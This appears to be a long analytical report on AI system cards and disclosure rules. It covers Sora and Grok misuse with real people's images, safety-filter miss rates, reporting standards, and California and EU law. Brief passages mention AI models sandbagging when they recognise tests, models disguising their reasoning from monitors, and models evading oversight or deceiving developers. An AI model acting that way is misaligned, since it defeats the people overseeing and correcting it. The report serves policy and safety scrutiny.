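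The likeness rule clearly covered the actor Bryan Cranston, because he was alive. He told the performers' union SAG-AFTRA that Sora users had generated his appearance and voice without permission. OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails (Combs, 2025, *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains*). A published failure rate for the rule would have helped readers judge how common such failures were.

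Some later changes loosened the rules. On 23 March 2026, OpenAI announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI said it applied particularly strict filters to these videos, and even stricter ones when a photograph included a child.

An attestation is much weaker than the consent system OpenAI had built for cameos, which it now called characters. A user who wanted to humiliate a former partner could tick the box without that person's consent. With a character, the person depicted could decide who used it, withdraw permission, and see every video made with it, including other people's drafts. OpenAI described no such control for someone who appeared in another user's photograph, apart from the general option to report a video.

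According to the March post, OpenAI also scanned transcripts of generated speech, tried to block music that imitated living artists, and kept search tools that could trace a video or its audio back to Sora. The post included no scores for these measures or for the new photo uploads. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* noted that the post was a company's explanation of its product and included no external evaluation data.

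A day later OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to Sora's heavy use of scarce computing power. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API, through which outside developers used the model.

### Grok and photographs of real people

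Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have it alter photographs of real people with a short written request. Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that they used it to undress children and place them in sexualized positions. Vergnolle reports that users made and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

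The research group AI Forensics examined pictures from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. Because so few pictures fell into the youngest group, misjudging the ages of even a small share of adults could noticeably change the 2%.

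The 53% is not a measure of abuse, because minimal attire includes swimwear and some people may have asked for such pictures of themselves. It still suggests that Grok's safeguards were weak. If even a fifth of the minimal-attire pictures were abusive, they made up about a tenth of Grok's output. A product that blocked 99% of hostile requests and fulfilled every innocent one would reach that share only if about 92% of all requests were hostile. In that case, either nearly all requests to Grok were hostile or its safeguards let through far more than 1% of those that were.

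In its published response, X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning may deter some people, but it does not help people shown in images that have already spread. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor.

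Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that the regulator is examining, among other things, whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and updated that assessment before making significant changes to the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

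Ofcom also looked into whether xAI had broken any rules, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission opened its own investigation. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the British case. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new rule or only better enforcement of existing ones.

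Any developer could have foreseen this misuse, since OpenAI had described the danger of altering people's photographs in its GPT-4o addendum nine months earlier and had barred edits of children's photographs for that reason. A useful card for a photo-editing tool would report whether users can alter pictures of strangers, what the tool does when the person is a child, and how often requests to remove clothing succeed.

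OpenAI's addendum answers only the first two of these questions. For erotic content, it reports that 97.9% of results were safe on 364 prompts from human red teamers and 99.2% on 927 automated prompts. But it doesn't separate edits of real people's photographs from invented scenes. The Sora card comes closer, with a separate score for sexual content that uses a real person's likeness.

### Addenda, successor cards and quiet edits

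Each of these products changed after release, and the public's knowledge of it changed too. A developer can respond with an addendum, as OpenAI did when it added image generation to GPT-4o. An addendum suits a new feature because it can focus on the risks the feature adds. It also leaves the original card intact as a record of what the developer disclosed at launch.

The next major version may instead get its own card. In April 2026, OpenAI published one for ChatGPT Images 2.0, with a more informative test than the addendum's. OpenAI generated pictures from adversarial prompts, had an automated grader judge each picture ten times, and recorded which layer of the safety stack would have caught the unsafe ones. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before drawing.

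| Images 2.0 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two modes look equally safe in the last row for different reasons. The thinking mode turns many hostile requests into harmless pictures, so the filters have less to catch. But they miss about three times as large a share of the remaining bad pictures as they do in standard mode. If someone found a prompt that stopped the thinking mode from softening requests, the filters might offer less protection than they do in standard mode. The higher miss rate may instead reflect that the few bad pictures the thinking mode still makes are the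 most ambiguous ones, which would be hard for any filter to catch.

The table also shows that the second layer is worth having. If the two checks in standard mode made mistakes independently, 2.9% of the bad pictures would get past both. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the checks miss the same pictures only slightly more often than they would by chance.

A later system card can fill a gap in an earlier document. In a footnote to the 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that the launch had not triggered any severe-risk tests beyond those run for GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had named weapon schematics as a danger. For Images 2.0, it added the bioweapons expert's review and used 772 images to test the monitor that now screens for dangerous biological material.

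But the new card also dropped much of what the old one had covered. It has no rate of wrongful refusals, no bias results and no scores for the classifier that detects children in uploaded photographs. It doesn't mention the refusal for living artists or the opt-out for public figures, so readers can't tell whether those rules still applied. The headline measure also changed, so the drop from 2.9% in the addendum to 0.87% in the new card doesn't mean that unsafe results fell by two thirds.

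A developer may also edit the existing card. The online version of the o3 card now has a banner marking the system as no longer in production. The card's listed publication date is 1 March 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released o3. This is clearly an error, because OpenAI describes o3 in the card as the first launch under a version of its Preparedness Framework that dates from April 2025.

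On 24 April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the o3 card about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One test measured whether a monitor could detect unsafe behaviour by reading the reasoning. Another measured whether o3 could follow instructions about how to reason. It rarely could, and its score approached 1% for long chains. This is mildly reassuring, because a model with little control over its reasoning would be less able to disguise what it was doing.

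OpenAI labelled the new section with the date, which is good practice. But the section includes the words "We assess GPT-5.2 Thinking", which is a different and later model, while the text about the results discusses o3 and o1. The sentence may be left over from another card, but readers have to work that out themselves. The addition shows that OpenAI was willing to extend the card a year after release, but it reported on o3's reasoning and not on the geolocation ability that users had made famous within a day of the launch.

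A model's scores can change after release without any edit to its card. In the o3 card, OpenAI explained that its comparison figures for models still in use, such as o1, came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from the scores published at launch. So o1 may have different safety scores in its own card and in o3's. This is a sensible way to compare current products, but a reader can't tell which update changed o1's score, or when.

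OpenAI put a single sentence on the web page for its *Sora 2 System Card* stating that the product was no longer available as of 26 April 2026. The notice prevents confusion about what people can still use, but it doesn't cover the videos they had already downloaded, which will circulate for years. The card had listed internal detection tools among its safeguards, and someone trying to prove that a video is fake would want to know whether OpenAI still runs them.

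Developers sometimes change a product but leave the old description in place. On the web page with Sora's retirement notice, for example, OpenAI still describes the launch restriction on uploading photographs of people, although it relaxed that restriction in March 2026. OpenAI had warned in the card that specific safeguards might change, but the warning did not help readers find out which ones had.

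### What a dated change log would add

A change log is a list at the top or end of a document that records each revision and its date. Software companies publish such lists routinely. For Sora 2, OpenAI could have written most of one from its own announcements and those of the people affected:

| Date | What changed | What readers would also need |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Launch, with a block on public figures and on other real people who have not consented | Failure rate for the block, and whether it covers the dead |
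| 16 October 2025 | Pause on depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. | How other estates can object |
| By 20 October 2025 | Stronger guardrails after Bryan Cranston's complaint | Failure rate before and after |
| 23 March 2026 | Announcement that users may upload photographs of people if they attest to consent | Test results for edits of real people, including children |
| 26 April 2026 | App and website closed | Whether the tracing tools still work |

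The information in the middle column alone would have saved readers from piecing the history together from a union's statement, news reports, a blog post and a help page. Filling in the right-hand column would require OpenAI to rerun its tests when it changes the product. That would take more work, but the company already has the prompts and an automated way of grading the results.

A developer could limit the log to changes that make a sentence in the card untrue or a published score out of date. The log would then include a decision to allow photo uploads, but not a few words added to a blocklist. Without such a limit, a developer could reasonably object that it adjusts its filters all the time, and that listing every adjustment would be useless to readers and helpful to attackers. An attacker would learn very little from a note that the failure rate for unauthorized likenesses had fallen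 from one figure to another.

The log should link to earlier versions, since a reader who sees only the latest text can't check what the developer disclosed at launch. Once the feature is widely used, the log could also report roughly how many requests it receives and what share of a random sample broke the rules. Readers could then estimate the number of harmful outputs without guessing how many people were asking for them.

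## Proposed reporting standards, and how far published cards meet them

Researchers have proposed several standards for what a system card should contain, and some have used their standards to grade the documents developers publish.

### The AI Transparency Atlas

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documents for five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so a reader comparing two cards may not know where to find the same fact in each.

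They then drew up a scorecard with eight weighted sections:

| Section | Weight | Some of the fields |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception, bias |
| Critical risk | 20% | Weapons, cyber risk, manipulation, child safety, privacy |
| Model details | 15% | Version, release date, architecture |
| Model data | 15% | Training data and how the developer processed it |
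| Intended use | 10% | Intended users, out-of-scope uses |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Inputs, outputs, token count |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware, energy use |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Safeguards |

The paper describes the scorecard as having 23 subsections, but its table lists 36.

The grading is automatic. A program searches public documents for each field, three language models label what it finds as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Grading 50 models this way cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

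The 50 models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these fields is worth four points per model, so the maximum loss on each was 200, and the models earned only about a quarter of the available points on deception. The ranking partly reflects the weights, though. Privacy is worth two points per model, so its maximum loss was 100, and it would have ranked below all three even if every developer had disclosed nothing about it.

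Among the Hugging Face cards, more than 90% covered architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, 60% bias, 60% out-of-scope uses, and 20% interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings). Mamirov and colleagues write that safety-critical categories often fall below 50%, but interpretability is the only one that does among the percentages they give in the text. Lack of detail was a more common problem than omission, since many cards mentioned safety or bias but said little about either.

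Even a "detailed" label shows only that a document contains specific information, not that the developer ran a good test. The o3 card's table on person identification might well get that label, despite its unlabelled scores and missing prompt counts. A majority vote won't correct this if the table impresses all three graders.

xAI's high score is a warning against reading the results as a measure of safety. Mamirov and colleagues noted that its documents for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. Within weeks of the paper, X users were getting Grok to undress people in photographs. The two facts don't conflict, because the score measured what xAI had written down.

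### The Transparency Index and OpenAI's o3 documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford CRFM, grades companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, and it requires more detail. To earn the point for training data size, a developer must give a figure for each modality, such as the number of images and the hours of audio. In the o3 card, OpenAI wrote that its data processing included "rigorous filtering". Neither that statement nor one about filtering out personal information earned a point, because the graders wanted a list of every processing method.

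The first 29 indicators concern training data and computing power. OpenAI received one point out of 29 for o3 and o4-mini because it named its web crawler and explained how website owners can block it. The graders found this information in another OpenAI article, so the system card earned no points on these subjects.

These zeros don't show that o3 is unsafe, but training data can hint at what a multimodal model will be able to do. If a developer disclosed that it had trained a model on a huge set of street photographs labelled with their locations, outsiders would have good reason to test the model's ability to geolocate photos before the public discovered it.

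Companies can also earn points on the Index by admitting bad practice or ignorance. For example, a company can earn the point on the pay and working conditions of the people who produce its data by stating that it doesn't know them. That is reasonable in a measure of transparency, but a high score doesn't show that the company behaves well.

In the December 2025 edition of the Index, the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared last place with 14. xAI came close to the top in Mamirov and colleagues' assessment that same month, probably because the two assessments weight topics differently. Mamirov and colleagues give safety evaluation and critical risk 45% of the total, while at least 29 of the Index's 100 points are for data and computing power, about which companies disclose very little. A developer could therefore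 cite only its more favorable score and still be accurate.

### STREAM: how to report a test

Neither of these scorecards examines closely whether a reader could judge an individual test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, developers explain what each test measures, how they ran it, and how the result affected their decisions. A three-page template helps developers supply this information, and outsiders can use the standard to check whether a report contains enough detail to assess a test's rigour.

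OpenAI's report of o3's test on laboratory protocols already did some of this, giving a sample size, human scores for comparison and results for a helpful-only model. The person identification table in the same card had none of these. This suggests that OpenAI knew how to report a test well and took more care when the possible harm was catastrophic.

A complete report can still describe a poor test. If the test's questions have little to do with what a novice needs to make a weapon, describing them carefully helps a critic notice the weakness but doesn't fix it.

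### A safety card for open-weight models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters, run it on their own computers and modify it. The developer can't watch for misuse or block it, so preventing misuse depends more on documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

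| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 | 21.2% |

Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of these words than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

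Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords drawn from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency, to find out which risks they covered. The most common subjects were information security, in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, in 256. These counts are probably much too high, because the CBRN keywords include any word beginning with "capabilit", and the information security keywords include "capabilities" and "availability". A card that mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count as covering both subjects. The method also counts a sentence warning that the model may produce harmful content the same way as a thorough test.

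Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with a separate form for developers. It has no scoring system and consists mostly of tick-boxes and short answers. Developers state which tools the model can use, which earlier models it descends from, and whether other models produced its training data or judged its answers. They also describe how the model responds to direct harmful requests, rephrased ones, role-play and pressure over several turns, and report the size of the test set and who or what graded the answers. Numerical safety benchmarks are optional.

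One of the form's principles is "Heritage over Capability", meaning that where a model came from matters more than a list of what it can do. This makes sense for open-weight models, because a company that builds on one may inherit problems from an earlier model it has never heard of. But readers can't tell from a model's origins how well it identifies where a photograph was taken, unless somebody has tested one of the models it was built from.

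The form is unusual in asking developers to admit what they haven't tested. They can tick one box if they have "not comprehensively tested" multimodal safety, and another for use with tools. A company that saw the multimodal box ticked would know to run its own tests before letting customers upload pictures. But that box covers everything from faces and medical scans to cloned voices, so the company would still have to work out what to test.

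### Would any of these have required an entry on geolocation?

None of the four would have obliged OpenAI to report o3's ability to locate photographs.

On the scorecard by Mamirov and colleagues, the closest field to geolocation is privacy risks, worth 2% of the total. OpenAI could have earned that 2% with its results on faces and personal data. The researchers also suggest that every important model report a core list of 20 to 30 fields, including "known risk domains". A developer that hadn't tested geolocation could say the risk wasn't known.

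The 29 data and computing indicators in the Transparency Index don't cover what a model can do. An indicator for a list of capabilities or risks wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the developer would still choose what to list. STREAM would improve the report of a geolocation test, but it covers chemical and biological tests and doesn't specify which other abilities a developer should look for. The safety card by Chae and colleagues comes closest to solving the problem, since a developer could disclose the gap by ticking two boxes, but they didn't design it for closed models such as o3, which people can use only through the developer's service.

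Reporting standards list subjects in advance, so they can't include abilities nobody has thought of. They can still require a developer to describe how it searched for unexpected abilities: how many people explored the model freely, for how long, with which tools switched on, and what surprised them. A few testers with holiday photographs and web search would probably have discovered that o3 could work out where a photo was taken, because the public found this out within a day.

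Geolocation wasn't really unexpected either, since OpenAI had described it in 2023. A standard could require developers to report in every new card whether each risk from their earlier cards has grown, shrunk or stayed the same. That rule would have caught the omission without anyone having to predict anything. It would also be easy to enforce, since outsiders could compare the public cards.

### Gemini 4 Argon: 14 pages and 217

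More requirements lead to longer documents. In October 2026, Google published a 14-page model card for its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a separate 217-page safety report. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on 13 October, the date on the latest version of the model card.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses some of its length well. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks begins on page 21, and the ten pages before its conclusion cover how someone might cause harm, Google's own tests, tests by outsiders, and whether the model recognized it was being tested and underperformed on purpose. The report also has a section on elicitation. Readers need all of these to decide whether a low score means a weak model or a weak test.

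The short card is much less informative about safety, judging by the blogger thezvi's review. It lists general limitations such as hallucinations and occasional slowdowns, and reports that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". It doesn't give the thresholds or show how close Argon came to missing them.

Google was more forthcoming in the long report's summary, where it wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several of Google's capability thresholds. These thresholds concern help with major cyberattacks, help with biological threats, and the ability to evade human oversight.

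thezvi welcomed the length of the report but found it frustrating to read. He often met scores whose meaning he couldn't work out. He also accused Google of choosing its comparisons selectively, setting Argon against Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always came out ahead. The clearest case, he wrote, was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If he is right, some of the extra pages made the report less clear. Google could fix this cheaply by comparing Argon with the same two older models in every table.

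Critics of compulsory disclosure argue that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable professionals. This is a fair answer for companies that build on open-weight models, but it doesn't help the parents and women's shelters who need to know what a model can learn from a photograph and won't read 217 pages to find out. They need a page or two at the front with the main abilities, the failure rates and a comparison with the previous model, while specialists need the full report.

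Neither document is organized around images, audio or video. Google's framework for severe risks covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Google mostly covers image, audio and video generation in separate cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed 53 cards in November 2026, including those for Nano Banana 2.1 (images), Gemini 3.8 Audio (speech), Veo 3.1 Lite (video) and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

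Separate cards suit risks that come from a model's output, such as fake photographs or cloned voices, better than risks that come from what a model can work out from its input. Photo geolocation requires only a line of text from the model, so it belongs in the documents for the general model that reads the photograph. Readers have good reason to look for it in Google's documents, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than o3 and GPT-5 at precisely locating the DoxBench photographs with a single guess. However, geolocation fits none of the severe-risk domains around which Google built its longest tests.

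Google DeepMind's list also shows just one date for each card. Readers can see that Google updated the Argon card on 13 October, but not what it changed.

### A classifier card with its failures in it

OpenAI published a much more specific card in November 2026, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Older tools compare a picture with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so they miss new ones. The classifier instead looks for visual signs of abuse and scores each picture, which helps human reviewers decide what to examine first. OpenAI developed it with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and released it to selected organizations on 16 November, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

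The news coverage led with favourable numbers. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reported that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system, and that the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing system. The second result follows from the first, because if 52 alerts contain about as many abusive images as 100 did before, each alert is about 1.9 times as likely to be right.

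El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts on images from real use as new abuse material. This is roughly the classifier's precision. It doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed, which matters more for the children in them.

The card does address missed images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, praised OpenAI for describing the trade-off between precision and recall in detail and for reporting performance by estimated age, race and sex. Co-author Margaret Mitchell led the 2018 paper on model cards and had joined the criticism of other classifier makers in April.

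The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues cautioned that the gap matters in practice only if the test images resemble real ones, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They still expected OpenAI to find the cause and show improvement.

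A single overall score could easily have hidden the problem. If images tagged as Black made up a tenth of the test set and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, the overall detection rate would be 85.3%, less than three points below the rate for the other images. This is why Mitchell and colleagues asked in 2018 for results by group.

Rodriguez and colleagues also pointed out that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers publish no cards. For now, the one developer that disclosed its failures looks worse than its competitors.

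A classifier is easier to document than a general model because it performs one task, each test image has a right answer, and the developer knows in advance which mistakes to count. A card for a model that can read any photograph could not be as complete. But general models also rely on classifiers, and developers could report on those in the same way. In September, OpenAI gave no precision or recall for the biology safety model in ChatGPT Images 2.5, although two months later it published detailed performance figures for a classifier in a highly sensitive field.

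## What laws and public commitments require

Developers are not required to follow the standards that researchers propose, but the largest ones have made promises to governments and now also have legal duties. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, only the promises applied. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026.

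### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). They promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, any serious limits on performance, and a discussion of societal risks such as bias. Companies could leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

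The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which in July 2023 included GPT-4 and, for images, DALL·E 2. The text doesn't make clear whether that frontier moves as newer models are released. The promise covers nearly every major release since then if the frontier stays at 2023 levels. But if it moves, a company has to publish a report only when its model surpasses all its competitors' models, and a weaker product needs no report even if it has far more users. In a second round that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared each new model with the same company's most advanced existing one.

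If the promise covered o3, it gave OpenAI a good reason to report geolocation, which has obvious privacy implications. But the detailed wording refers to "known capabilities" and to evaluations the company conducted, so a developer that ran no test has an excuse. That excuse would be weak for OpenAI, which had known of the ability since 2023. The commitments also included no penalty.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A company could argue that the newer state laws have replaced them, but that argument would be weak on bias and privacy, which those laws mostly leave out of their reporting duties.

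In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, made further commitments at a summit in Seoul. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the 2023 promise on capabilities and limitations almost word for word. It leaves out the phrase about discussing societal risks, although the organisations separately promised to prioritize research on these risks.

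The main new promise companies made at Seoul was to publish a safety framework for severe risks. They also agreed to be open about how they carried it out, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Each company decides when this exception applies. They would share more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

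### California's public report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers anyone who has trained or started training a "frontier model". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks.

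The count includes any further training the developer does on an earlier model. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 3 × 10^25 more to teach it to reason, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and only the reasoning model would exceed the threshold.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its output modalities, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A developer can include these in a system card instead of writing a separate document. The law encourages fuller disclosure in line with industry best practice but doesn't require it.

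The item on modalities covers only output. For a model that gives an address in reply to a photograph, "text" would be a complete answer, and the reader wouldn't learn that the model accepts photographs. The developer of a model that speaks would have to list audio but wouldn't have to say whether the model can copy a voice.

The items on intended uses and restrictions could reveal a little more. If a developer forbids using its model to track people, the report would have to include that restriction, and a reader might suspect that the model can do this but wouldn't know how well.

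Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved and what other steps they took to follow the safety framework that the law requires them to publish.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

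- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds are much lower than those OpenAI uses to define severe harm in its framework. But the single-incident rule excludes harms that happen to one person at a time. If ten thousand stalkers each used a model to find one victim, no single incident would come near the threshold. The thousands of abuse images that people made with Grok would not count either.

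A substantially modified version of a frontier model needs a transparency report, as a new model does, but SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide, so in practice they write their own rule. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, it changed the model's output modalities, which would probably count as a substantial modification under today's law. Giving a model web search might change none of the seven items required in the report, even though search can make the model better at working out where a photograph was taken.

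Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead the public about how they follow their frameworks. A false claim that a model never reveals home addresses would not break either rule, but it might break consumer law. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that could harm security, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow.

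Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced the cap from $10 million while revising the bill, according to an analysis for the state legislature. For a company just large enough to count as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and published no report would face no penalty under it.

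### What Europe asks for, and who receives it

The EU's AI Act applies to many more models than California's law. It requires documentation for general-purpose models and adds stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show in another way that they comply.

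Most of the information goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products:

| Document | Who receives it | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Downstream companies; the AI Office on request | Contact details for requesting it |
| Safety and Security Model Report | The AI Office, normally by release | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
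| Serious incident report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nothing |

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has tick-boxes for text, image, audio and video input, and marks this item for downstream companies as well as the authorities. This fills the gap in California's list, but only for readers who receive the form. The form is also brief, with a recommended length of 20 words for the description of the model's architecture. A company building a photo app would learn from the tick-box that the model accepts pictures, but not that it can work out where a house in a picture is.

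According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a downstream company can ask a developer for more information. The developer must normally answer within 14 days if the company needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, but it may still protect trade secrets. It must also keep old versions of its documentation until ten years after the model's release, so a regulator could compare them. The chapter only encourages developers to consider publishing any of this.

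For models with systemic risk, the Model Report requires far more than California's transparency report. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in a copy hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets out what the report must contain. The developer must describe the model's capabilities and how they differ from those of its other models, and justify its decision that the risks are acceptable. It must report all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with the scoring and elicitation methods and any human scores for comparison. It must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office could use these to check, for example, whether a "refusal" was really a refusal, which readers of a system card usually can't do.

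Developers must update the report if a change seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code cites access to additional tools as an example of such a change, which is much clearer than California's "substantially modified". Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a change log. The public would find these useful too, but the report mainly goes to the AI Office.

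A Model Report might cover geolocation, depending on how the developer judges the risk. Under the code, every developer must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and must consider examples that include threats to privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale.

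A developer could argue that photo geolocation does not meet the first condition, since people and older models can do it too. The developer would have to describe how it identified and analysed the risks, so the AI Office could challenge the argument. The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as part of systemic risk evaluations. Such testing could easily reveal that a model can work out where photographs were taken, but the code would not oblige the developer to tell the public.

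The public summary describes the risk results and safeguards at a high level. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken those safeguards if published. They don't have to publish a summary at all if the model qualifies under the code as at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

A developer must send its first report of a serious incident within two days for serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Harm to one person can be enough to require a report. If a stalker killed someone after a model had revealed the victim's address, the developer might have to report the death within ten days of learning of the model's role.

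California's incident rules would not normally cover that death, because they concern catastrophic harm, stolen model weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. The developer must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The contrast is accurate for what developers disclose when they release a model, but California also keeps incident reports confidential, along with assessments of models that large developers use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of incidents that doesn't identify the companies.

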